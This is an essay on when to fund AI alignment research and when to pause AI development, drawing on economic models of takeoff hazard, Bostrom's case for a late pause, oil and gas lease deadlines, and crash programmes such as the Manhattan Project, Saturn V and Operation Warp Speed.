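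The value becomes negative shortly before month 16. Most of the decline comes from *w*, because a more capable model is more dangerous to keep running. The benefit of learning falls slowly at first, since Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the last three months.

A longer pause of twelve months at the start works the same way. It adds enough knowledge to multiply all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the hazard, for a total of 0.511 and a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

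That 40 percent is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judged that a rule limiting the risk that companies may take would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this rule as equivalent to a year's pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. The 0.117 is therefore the group's judgment converted into different units. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

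The 75 percent is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan's companion paper on competition between AI companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also tries 25 percent.

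With a 25 percent probability, and a pause that reduces hazard in the same proportion, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.024 instead of 0.117. Its value still becomes negative at the same time as before, because *A* and *w* shrink together. The overall level of risk therefore affects how much a pause is worth, but not when it stops being worthwhile.

Most funders can't order a company to pause, but they can pay for extra research while development continues. They gain *mA* without the added danger *w*. In the model, the benefit falls from 0.119 to 0.057 by month 17, but late research still helps.

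But Gan also assumes that knowledge protects people as soon as researchers produce it. If results took six months to reach developers, research funded in month 11 would have the value the model assigns to month 17, which is 0.057, and research funded from month 12 onwards would have no value. With a one-year lead time, funding would have to begin before month 6 to have any value.

### When later learning beats earlier learning

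Researchers may learn faster once they have more capable models to study, and their findings may be less likely to go out of date. Gan derived an exact condition for these advantages to outweigh the disadvantages of waiting. The condition compares two pauses of equal length, one starting at *t*₁ and the other later, at *t*₂.

Let *λ* be the hazard at each date without an extra pause, and *T* the end of the takeoff. The early pause leaves *z*₁ of extra knowledge at each later date, and the late pause leaves *z*₂. The danger added during the pauses themselves is *E*₁ and *E*₂. The late pause gives a lower probability of catastrophe if

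∫ from *t*₂ to *T* of *λ*(*e*^(−*z*₁) − *e*^(−*z*₂)) > ∫ from *t*₁ to *t*₂ of *λ*(1 − *e*^(−*z*₁)) + *E*₂ − *E*₁

The left side is the extra protection that better knowledge provides after *t*₂. The right side is the protection people go without between the two dates, plus the added danger of pausing with a more capable model.

Suppose the cumulative hazard is 0.2 between the two dates and 1.0 afterwards. An early pause adds 0.8 of lasting knowledge. By the later date research is half as productive again, so the same pause adds 1.2, but it also adds 0.02 more danger while it lasts. The left side is then

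1.0 × (*e*^(−0.8) − *e*^(−1.2)) = 0.148

and the right side is

0.2 × (1 − *e*^(−0.8)) + 0.02 = 0.130

Waiting is slightly better. But if the hazard between the two dates were 0.3, the right side would be 0.185 and pausing early would be better. Whether a 50% rise in productivity justifies waiting therefore depends on how dangerous the intervening period is.

Gan applied the condition to a 12-month pause in which all the computing power for capability research is moved to safety research, so that knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. He varied how much the productivity of safety research rises over the takeoff and how much of the early knowledge is still useful at the end.

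| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

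Starting at once is best or practically best in three of the four cases. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, choosing the best start date instead of starting at once lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent. The gain is larger if the takeoff lasts 36 months. Under the same two conditions, starting in month 26 then reduces the risk by 50.0 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for starting at once.

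Tripling productivity doesn't change the best date in the second row because a year's pause at this speed already removes about 89 percent of the later hazard, leaving little for better research to remove. With the same inputs, however, Gan's formulas imply that a very short pause would be worth about 4 percent more around month 8 than at the start. Someone who can pay for only a little research therefore has more reason to wait for better tools than someone who can pay for a large programme.

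Loss of knowledge makes new research more attractive later, because less of it goes out of date before the end. But it also reduces what researchers already know, so the danger of pausing with an advanced model rises. In the third row these effects nearly cancel out, and starting two months later improves the result by only 0.03 points.

### Why a late rush achieves little

In Gan's model, moving all of the company's computing power to safety research gives that research 20 times its usual share, but knowledge then grows only 2.74 times as fast. At that rate, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

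This limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose it wants to keep the industry's hazard below about 0.05 a month and delay the takeoff by no more than a year, so that a rival country can't catch up. Before any safety research, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the hazard limit. Getting it that low would require halving it 5.8 times, which would take 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The takeoff may last at most 30 months, so this is possible in theory. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

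The regulator could try to find out how productive safety research is before committing to a plan. If it knew that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, its cheapest plan in the model would cost customers 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If it knew only that productivity was at least 0.69 of that level, the plan would have to guard against weaker research and would cost 13 percent. A first stage of research whose effect on risk was measured could therefore be valuable even if the method tested had little promise.

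*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about research that continues without a pause. It considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety researchers. The company should do this mainly at the beginning, when knowledge can protect against the most remaining danger and customers lose less by giving up computing power. If the loss of service to customers is limited, this plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower.

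The advice would change if safety research became productive much faster than he assumes. He also notes that some earlier economic models recommend moving resources towards safety over time, because richer societies care more about survival than about extra consumption. His model doesn't include this effect, and its danger ends with the takeoff, so there is less reason to save resources for later.

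### Bostrom's case for a pause near the end

For many of the inputs he considers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends the opposite order, which is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before releasing it fully. This is partly because he wants to maximise the expected remaining life of people alive today, adjusted in some versions for its quality. People continue to die of disease and old age during a delay, which counts against delay on this measure.

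In Bostrom's simplest example, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would improve so much. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. He then adds the option to wait while safety research reduces the risk.

The pattern Bostrom finds also appears in a simplified calculation. Suppose the risk of launching is 50 percent today and falls at a steady rate. Waiting a year makes the launch safer, but each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. With Bostrom's life expectancy figures, the best waiting times are as follows.

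| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 5% |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety research progresses very slowly, and people don't need to wait long if it progresses quickly. Bostrom finds the longest delays when progress is between these extremes, and most of his delays are under ten years. The delays are longer if people discount the distant future, and shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now.

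A funder mainly concerned with human survival might not accept these delays, because Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations. He mentions that his earlier work showed that counting those interests could justify very long delays. A funder who gave weight to future generations would therefore tolerate less risk at launch and want more safety research first.

Bostrom's case for a late pause and Gan's for an early one also depend on different views of the research. Gan credits Bostrom with the idea that more capable models could make safety research more productive, and therefore tested rising productivity. In Gan's model, that gain has to be weighed against the danger of keeping an advanced model running during a pause. If productivity tripled and the company could store the model safely, his formulas imply that a short pause around month 14 would be worth about a fifth more than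 one at the start. If productivity stayed constant, the early pause would be better even with safe storage. The case for a late pause therefore requires better research tools, a secure way to store the model, and a company willing to stop.

Competition may make that last condition the hardest to meet. In Gan's model of three competing companies, the takeoff lasts 18 months if they race, but would last 69 months under a common limit on capability research that served their joint interests. If one company slows down alone, the others only partly match it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Gan cites one such risk: computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, so AI might advance much faster when it ended.

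## How oil and gas firms act when a drilling right is about to expire

An oil and gas lease gives a firm the option to drill on somebody else's land before a fixed date. States such as Louisiana and Oklahoma publish when firms began drilling each well, so researchers can observe what firms actually do when they face a deadline, whereas theory and numerical models describe what they should do.

### How a lease works

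Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, describe the usual American oil and gas lease. The firm pays the landowner a sum on signing and later a royalty, typically 12.5 to 25 percent of the revenue from the oil or gas. The lease also sets a *primary term*, typically three to ten years. The firm loses the lease if it has no producing well when the term ends. Otherwise, it keeps the lease for as long as production continues and can drill more wells whenever it likes.

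This last rule can make a money-losing well worth drilling. Suppose a well costs 10 and would produce gas worth 9. The land has room for two more wells, and there is a 30 percent chance that prices will later rise enough for each of them to earn 3. The right to drill them is worth 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8. The first well loses 1 but preserves 1.8, so the firm should drill it before the lease runs out. It has no reason to drill much earlier, because until then it keeps the right without paying for a well.

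For an ordinary option with a fixed expiry, the hurdle multiple falls to 1 on the last day. In this example it falls below 1, because the first well is worth more to the firm than the gas it produces. There is a 70 percent chance that prices never rise enough for the firm to drill again, which would leave one well on land with room for three.

### Drilling before the deadline in Louisiana

Herrnstadt and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the Haynesville Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation where a drilling rush began in about 2008. Firms extract the gas by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure water, a process called fracking. Louisiana divides the land into units of about one square mile. Each has space for several wells, but a single well preserves every current lease in the unit.

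The data cover 1,226 units and 38,694 leases. About 92 percent of the leases had a primary term of three years, and 78 percent let the firm pay for an extension, nearly always of two years. Herrnstadt and colleagues compared the date of each unit's first well with the date its first lease expired, and found that drilling rose sharply just before expiry.

*Supplement to “Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development”* (2024) reports a formal test. It fits a smooth curve to the number of wells that firms began in each quarter before and after expiry, then measures how far the quarters around the deadline depart from that curve. In the last quarter before expiry, firms began 61 more wells than the curve predicted, with a standard error of about 6. That was roughly three times the predicted number. The quarter after expiry showed no clear excess. Two years later, in the last quarter before extensions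 ran out, firms began 22 more wells than predicted.

High gas prices don't explain the rise in drilling before leases expire. Prices and lease signings both peaked in early 2008, but drilling peaked about two years later, shortly before many leases were due to end. The rise also remained when Herrnstadt and colleagues accounted for differences between calendar quarters. Its timing shifted with the deadline as well, since where the first lease to expire included an extension, drilling rose less before the original date and more before the extended one.

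About 42 percent of the units had no Haynesville well, so many firms apparently let the right lapse. Of the units where firms did drill, 74 percent had only one well, and many still had only one in March 2017, years after most of the leases would have ended. One would expect this if firms drilled largely to keep the land.

Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated profits using a model in which a firm decides each quarter whether to drill, given gas prices, the cost of renting a rig and the likely amount of gas. They applied it to the first wells in 73 units. Wells that firms drilled when no lease was about to expire earned $1.18 million on average. When leases on more than a tenth of a unit's land were about to expire, the average was $0.24 million, and 37 percent of the wells lost money.

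The sample has only 73 wells, and the profits are estimates from a model. Wells begun just before expiry had fairly normal costs, water use and output, so the low profits don't seem to come from firms drilling token wells to satisfy the contract.

### When a deadline does harm and when it helps

A deadline that makes firms rush to drill may not make people worse off, because it may offset the delay that royalties cause. If a well costs 10 and yields gas worth 12, drilling it creates a gain of 2. But after a 25 percent royalty, the firm receives only 9 and would lose 1, so it waits for a higher price.

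Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated four leases on a unit with average geology. Total surplus is the combined gain to the firm and the landowner after tax, including the value of gas still in the ground if the lease lapses, since a firm can sign a new lease and drill later.

| Lease | Chance of a well within five years | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 30% | $2.60 million |
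| Five-year deadline only | 90% | $2.14 million |
| 25% royalty only | 8% | $1.71 million |
| Royalty and deadline | 25% | $1.76 million |

Under the first lease, the firm has the right incentives because it pays all the costs and gets all the revenue. Adding only a deadline triples the chance of drilling and reduces the surplus by 18 percent, because firms drill when they would have done better to wait for a higher price. Adding the deadline to a royalty brings the chance of drilling back near the best level and raises the surplus slightly.

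Averaged over all the land in Herrnstadt and colleagues' sample, the deadline recovers 7.3 percent of the value that the royalty destroys. They give three reasons why the figure is so low. Firms still crowd their drilling into the last few months before the deadline. The deadline speeds up only the first well on a unit, because drilling that well removes the pressure to drill the others. And the deadline doesn't stop firms from using too little water, which the royalty leads them to do because they pay for all of the water but keep only three quarters of the extra revenue.

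They then removed the last two problems from the model, first separately and then together.

| Share of the royalty's damage that the deadline recovers | Room for three wells | Room for one well |
|---|---|---|
| More water produces more gas | 7.3% | 21.0% |
| Water makes no difference | 17.2% | 42.6% |

The 42.6 percent figure is for something like a conventional gas field, where one well drains the land it holds and large-scale fracking isn't necessary. Kellogg thinks the effect of a single well may explain some legal disputes. In *Drilling Activity in the Months Around Lease Expiration*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), he mentions that Louisiana landowners have gone to court over the state's rules for grouping land, and that owners elsewhere have added clauses to stop one well from holding a large area.

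Even this small benefit exists only if firms have already signed the lease. When Herrnstadt and colleagues also let the landowner set the signing payment, a five-year deadline reduced the share of firms that would accept the lease from 48 to 39 percent and lowered total surplus from $3.88 million to $3.77 million.

The benefit of a deadline also depends on the gas remaining available after the lease lapses. If the surplus excludes the land's value after that point, adding a deadline to the royalty lowers the surplus from $1.71 million to $0.76 million. This version is closer to alignment research, where nobody can take up the option again once transformative AI has arrived. The loss-making wells preserved one firm's claim to gas that another firm could have leased later, so part of the money was wasted from society's point of view. However, a funder that pays to keep a research direction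 possible may be preserving something that everybody would otherwise lose.

### Whether firms wait for the right moment

Firms clearly respond to deadlines, but this doesn't show whether they weigh the value of waiting as option theory recommends. To test that, Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared oil drilling in Texas with the expected volatility of oil prices. He found that firms responded to changes in volatility about as strongly as the theory prescribes, and estimated that a firm would lose a significant amount by ignoring those changes.

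*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2019) studied 2,853 units in Oklahoma where a first gas well already held the land. Firms could drill further wells for as long as the first one produced, typically at least 20 years, so these options had almost no deadline. By the end of 2016, firms had used 680 of them. A firm was 14 percent less likely to drill in a given month when the expected volatility of gas prices was one standard deviation higher, and 26 percent more likely when the gas price was one standard deviation higher. Both responses are in the direction option theory predicts.

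The firms nevertheless tended to drill too early. When they drilled, the average project was worth $6.66 million, or 1.41 times its cost of about $4.74 million. According to the standard option formula, they should have waited until it was worth $7.08 million, or 1.49 times its cost. The difference is modest, and its size depends on the data and the assumptions. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard's *Real Option Exercise* (2017), an earlier draft based on a single Oklahoma gas field, put the profit at the time of drilling 52 percent below the recommended level, compared with 18 percent in the later version.

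Firms may have seemed hasty partly because the formula omitted information they had. Décaire and colleagues found that a firm was 11 to 38 percent more likely to drill when competitors' drilling on neighbouring land was one standard deviation higher. Firms can learn from a neighbour's well which depths and fracking methods work, and they responded mainly to experienced competitors.

Neighbours might also drill at the same time because they share the same rock. To separate the two explanations, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that a firm with many good sites drills its best ones first. A well's rank among a competitor's projects affects when the competitor drills it, but should have no direct bearing on the land next door. Firms still responded to the part of their neighbours' drilling that this ranking predicted.

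Among wells with drilled neighbours, the estimated share that firms began too early was 57 percent when the estimate used only the unit's first well, and 44 percent when it also included the neighbours' wells. This is a real-world example of firms learning from other firms' spending, and in Oklahoma what they learned made them more willing to invest.

### From leases to research grants

The lease data support two limited conclusions about alignment funding. Decision-makers who lose little by holding an option may wait until shortly before it expires to use it, then accept projects they would have rejected earlier. A small commitment made before the deadline can also keep a much larger option open.

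Preparatory research can play the same role as the first well. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive in five years, and a research direction needs two years of preparation by a small team, then one year of work by a large one. If the funder starts the small team within two years, it can wait until the end of the fourth year to decide whether to fund the large team. If it starts later, it loses that option. The preparation may therefore be worth funding even if the full direction looks slightly unprofitable today, just as the loss-making well was worth drilling. However, the small team gives the funder only two more years to decide, whereas a gas well can hold a lease for decades.

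A funder of alignment research would take a much greater risk than a gas firm by waiting until the last moment to start, as in the Haynesville's rush to drill before leases expire. The firm knows when its lease ends, but the funder doesn't know the last date when starting research would still be useful.

Drilling is also quick, taking a few days to a few weeks according to Décaire and colleagues, plus a few more days for fracking. Haynesville firms usually didn't have to finish by the deadline, because a lease typically continued while the firm was still drilling or fracking. Starting before the deadline doesn't help a research funder in the same way, since unfinished research gives developers little to use.

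The wells on a unit also depend on one another much less than the steps of a research programme do. An earlier well may teach a firm where to drill, but the gas is there either way, and a firm can drill several wells at once. In Oklahoma, firms drilled 90 percent of the additional wells on a unit at the same time as the first additional one. A firm that delays drilling can therefore catch up by hiring more rigs. A funder can catch up in a similar way on research that can be done in parallel, but not on research where each step depends on the one before.

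## Crash programmes that skipped stages

Gas firms can wait until shortly before a deadline to drill because a well takes only weeks. When a project takes years, waiting for good evidence may mean missing the deadline. The US government has several times committed before it had that evidence, including when it built the atomic bomb, sent astronauts to the Moon and bought Covid-19 vaccines. Each time, managers skipped or overlapped stages that engineers normally complete in order.

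| | Atomic bomb | Saturn V Moon rocket | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before Germany had a bomb, date unknown | Moon landing by the end of the 1960s | As soon as possible, with a target of January 2021 |
| Usual sequence | Laboratory, pilot plant, full-scale plant | Test flights that add one working stage at a time | Three phases of trials, approval, mass production |
| What managers did instead | Built several full-scale plants at once | Flew every stage on the first flight | Overlapped the trials and made doses while they ran |
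| Cost | About $2.2 billion at the time | $180 million for the first rocket and spacecraft | More than $10 billion |
| Outcome | Two types of bomb by August 1945 | Successful first flight in 1967, landing in 1969 | Two authorised vaccines in December 2020 |

### Several routes to the atomic bomb

An atomic bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and in early 1942 nobody could make a useful amount of either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate because its atoms weigh almost the same as the rest. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built a working one. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that by 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, argued against choosing between the main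 methods early. They looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could put one six months or a year behind another, so a manager who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

A chemical company would normally build a full-size factory only after a process had worked in a laboratory and then in a pilot plant. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), a committee decided in November 1942 to skip the pilot plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, which would produce uranium-235, and for the reactor that would produce plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, he did this one day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction,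 in a reactor that initially produced half a watt. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, compared the main plutonium plant to a hydroelectric dam whose designers had experience only with a far smaller generator of a different type.

The planners didn't know how much material they needed for one bomb. When Groves asked how accurate the estimate was, scientists told him it was correct within a factor of ten. If they said a hundred pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from ten to a thousand.

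Many scientists initially thought high-speed gas centrifuges were the best way to separate uranium isotopes. But according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, by late 1942 an experimental machine was achieving only 60 percent of the predicted separation, and a small plant might have needed 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. The committee left centrifuges out of the full-scale programme, and Groves ruled out further extension of the work in January 1944. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* found that by then pilot units had come close to the theoretical enrichment. Centrifuges later became the world's standard method, so a deadline can eliminate an approach that would have worked with more time.

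A more serious failure involved the design of the bomb itself. The project favoured a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In April 1944, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have set off the reaction too early and fizzled. The project now had a way to make plutonium but no bomb that could use it. The gun still suited uranium-235, but the project did not have an adequate supply.

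Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had kept a small team working on a backup called implosion, which used explosives to crush a plutonium core from all sides. He reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. He also shut down part of the plutonium gun work in a way that let the laboratory restart it within a month, in case the new measurements were wrong.

The uranium plants were also in trouble, and Groves turned to thermal diffusion, a method that the project's leaders had earlier rejected. The US Navy had kept paying for research on it, and Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before other plants enriched it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, while the Navy's had 100. By 1945, operators were passing uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. Lenfle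 concludes that pursuing approaches in parallel lets managers combine them, move people between them and add new ones, as well as pick a winner.

The first test, which used the implosion design, succeeded on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier and had never built a working reactor, so the danger that had justified the hurry was already over. Anyone working to an unknown deadline risks spending money on unnecessary speed as well as finishing too late.

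### What parallel effort costs

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, analysed this kind of strategy for the US Air Force. He recommended parallel work when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

Suppose a funder has five independent approaches to a problem, and one success is enough. Each costs 10, takes two years and has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. Running them all at once therefore gives an 83 percent chance of success within two years, at a cost of 50.

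If the funder instead makes the attempts one at a time, it can stop at the first success. Four years is enough for two attempts, with a 51 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The funder pays for the second only if the first fails, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. Allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of success to 83 percent and the expected cost to about 28, but could take ten years.

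| Plan | Longest time needed | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at once | 2 years | 83% | 50 |
| One at a time, stopping after two | 4 years | 51% | 17 |
| Two at once, then the other three if both fail | 4 years | 83% | 35 |
| One at a time, trying all five if necessary | 10 years | 83% | 28 |
| Five pilots at once, then finishing one that works | 2 years | 83% | 17 |

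The third row shows that a funder with four years can choose an option between the extremes. The last row uses the earlier staging example, in which a pilot costs 2 and finishing the work costs another 8, and assumes that both fit into the two years. Five pilots then cost 10, and the funder pays the remaining 8 only once, if at least one pilot succeeds. This is why Nelson cared about the cost of prototypes. Lenfle quotes him recommending that managers start several efforts and drop some as their estimates improve.

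Each added approach is worth less than the one before, because it matters only if the others fail. If success is worth 100, the first approach adds 30 to the expected value, the second 21, the third 15, the fourth 10.3 and the fifth 7. If each costs 10, the funder should run four. This roughly agrees with the RAND research Lenfle describes, in which the benefit fell rapidly beyond three or four parallel attempts. If success were worth 1,000, the funder should run ten.

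*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise finds that it is worth supporting more approaches when the benefits are larger or when each approach is less likely to succeed. In the example with a prize of 100, it would be worth running only two approaches at once if each had a 0.6 chance of success. But an approach with a chance below 0.1 wouldn't be worth running at all, because it would cost more than its expected benefit.

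An uncertain deadline strengthens the case for parallel work, but doesn't always justify running every approach at once. Suppose the arrival hazard is a constant 20 percent, as in the earlier examples, and the funder stops paying if transformative AI arrives. Running all five approaches at once is better than trying them one at a time if success is worth more than about 170. But starting four and holding the fifth in reserve is better still unless success is worth more than about 530.

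These figures also depend on the approaches being independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption about future AI systems, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but running all five gives only a 49 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A funder buying several approaches as insurance should therefore look for ones that would fail for different reasons.

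### Flying the whole rocket at once

President Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. NASA's engineers would normally have tested the Saturn V rocket by flying its first stage alone, then adding the second stage, the third stage and the spacecraft on later flights. According to *Stages to Saturn* (2023), an official NASA history, this approach would have taken four flights, 12 extra months and hundreds of millions of dollars.

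George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in September 1963, when Congress was pressing for cuts in federal spending. Within two months, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), he ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would use all working stages and carry a complete spacecraft. He wanted astronauts aboard from the third flight instead of the seventh. Mueller expected this plan to save both time and money, whereas speed had added to the cost of the atomic bomb project.

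The rocket designer Wernher von Braun and his team were shocked. As he recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, experienced rocket engineers had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between test flights. The team eventually accepted the plan, partly because its opponents couldn't prove it would fail. Von Braun asked for a fallback in case of technical or funding problems.

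A rough calculation shows why the order could make sense even to a pessimist. Suppose every flight takes equally long to prepare, and the step-by-step plan needs four flights and never fails. If an all-up flight has a chance *p* of success and NASA repeats it until it works, NASA needs 1/*p* flights on average, which is fewer than four when *p* is above 25 percent. If investigating each failure took as long as preparing another flight, *p* would have to be above 40 percent for all-up testing to be faster on average.

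The gamble was also smaller than it might appear, because Mueller kept the tests of individual parts when he omitted the intermediate flights. NASA had already flown a nearly identical third stage on a smaller rocket. Engineers ran each first-stage engine on the ground for an average of 650 seconds, although it would fire for only about 150 seconds in flight.

Even so, the rocket took a long time to get ready. By March 1967, NASA had a list of 1,200 problems, and in June it had to take the assembled vehicle apart because of suspected welding faults. A countdown rehearsal that should have taken about a week took three. The rocket finally flew on 9 November 1967, 20 months after the date the old plan had set for a flight with only the first stage working. The old plan would probably have met many of the same faults, so the late launch doesn't show that all-up testing slowed the programme. The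 flight was an almost complete success, and von Braun admitted afterwards that he hadn't thought this possible on a first attempt.

The second flight, in April 1968, went much worse. Two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the engine failures to a fuel line that had survived every test on the ground. In those tests, air around the cold line had turned to liquid and damped its vibrations. When the engineers tested eight lines in a vacuum, all of them broke within 100 seconds.

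NASA replaced the part and put astronauts on the next Saturn V, which flew around the Moon that December. Its engineers could find the fault because they had recordings from a failed flight and could reproduce the conditions. A hidden fault in an alignment method could be harder to fix. If it first appeared in a system that people could no longer control, there might be no second attempt.

### Making vaccines before the results

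Covid-19 vaccine developers had no single deadline, because more people died with every month of delay. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Developers normally run three phases of human trials one after another, starting with small groups and ending with tens of thousands of people. They invest heavily in manufacturing only when a vaccine looks likely to succeed. In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies overlapped the trial phases and began producing doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

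The government placed large orders for six vaccines. Regulators authorised Pfizer-BioNTech's and Moderna's in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two never received US authorisation. Many other countries used AstraZeneca's, while Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older people. A government that had picked one of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of an authorised vaccine by the end of 2020.

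Candidates elsewhere failed too. Australia abandoned a University of Queensland vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021 after disappointing early trials, and in June the German company CureVac reported an efficacy of only 48 percent for its first vaccine.

Producing doses early is worthwhile if the time saved when a vaccine works is worth more than the doses wasted when it doesn't. Suppose a batch costs $1 billion, the vaccine has a 0.3 chance of working, and early production brings vaccination forward by four months if it works. The expected waste is 0.7 × $1 billion = $700 million, and the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months. Early production is therefore worthwhile if each month gained is worth more than about $580 million. In 2020, a month of the pandemic cost the United States far more than that.

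Operation Warp Speed fell far short of its target for doses, with companies releasing only about 64 million by the end of January 2021. It also took a different kind of risk from the bomb project. The government risked money by ordering untested vaccines, but regulators still waited for results from large trials before letting the public have them. A funder of alignment research can similarly pay to prepare a method for use while experiments continue, and ask developers to rely on it only if the experiments succeed.

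### When overlapping stages saves no time

The electromagnetic uranium plant, known as Y-12, was built without a pilot plant. Its first units started up between October and December 1943. Tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut down the first set of units and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The Department of Energy blames the lack of a pilot plant for these troubles, and reports that the first four sets didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

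A pilot plant might not have been quicker. Y-12's builders took about eight months from breaking ground to the first trial runs, so building and testing a pilot first could easily have taken longer than the four months they lost.

The F-35 fighter aircraft is a clearer failure. The US military began ordering production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun, in the hope of getting them into service sooner. Later tests revealed faults, and mechanics had to modify aircraft already delivered. Congress's auditors estimated the cost of this rework at about $1.7 billion for the first ten annual orders. In 2012, the Pentagon's acting head of purchasing called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice". The aircraft was originally due to enter service between 2010 and 2012, but the three US services that fly it declared it ready for combat only between 2015 and 2019.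 Software and design problems caused much of the delay, so overlapping testing and production was not the only reason, but the overlap raised costs and did not deliver a usable aircraft on time.

Committing at full scale from the start tends to save time if fixing faults later is quicker than looking for them first. The F-35 programme is evidence for Roberts and Weitzman's advice to run cheap, informative tests before expensive engineering.

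### Why famous successes are a biased sample

People remember the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes because they succeeded. Suppose governments ran 100 crash programmes and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote about half the successes but only one in 20 of the failures, a reader would find ten successes and four failures, and might conclude that crash programmes usually work.

The US government increased spending on energy research after two oil crises in the 1970s. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, writes that people have generally judged the results less successful than the atomic bomb or Apollo. Money alone doesn't explain the difference. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* puts yearly spending, in 2008 dollars, at roughly $4.4 billion for the bomb, $7 billion for Apollo and slightly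 under $3.4 billion for energy research after the first oil shock. Energy research therefore received about three quarters as much a year as the bomb, although this was a much smaller share of the economy.

One likely reason is that a new energy source has to attract many buyers. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that the bomb and Apollo each served a single government customer and didn't depend on wide adoption by firms and individuals. Alignment research is somewhere in between, because only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, but an outside funder usually can't order them to adopt the results.

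A single success is also weak evidence that a gamble was wise. The first Saturn V could easily have worked even if its chance of success had been only 50 percent, and Mueller's decision would look just as good today. The calculation that a 25 or 40 percent chance was enough supports his decision better than the flight's success does.

Clear tests of success made parallel work much more useful in all three programmes. Researchers can see whether a bomb explodes, and they can count who falls ill in a vaccine trial. They have no equally decisive test of whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable system. The 83 percent chance in the example with five approaches assumes that the funder can recognise a success. If it had to choose one of the five blindly, the chance that its choice worked would still be 30 percent, however much it had spent on the others. But developers wouldn't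 need to know which method worked if they could safely apply all five to the same system.

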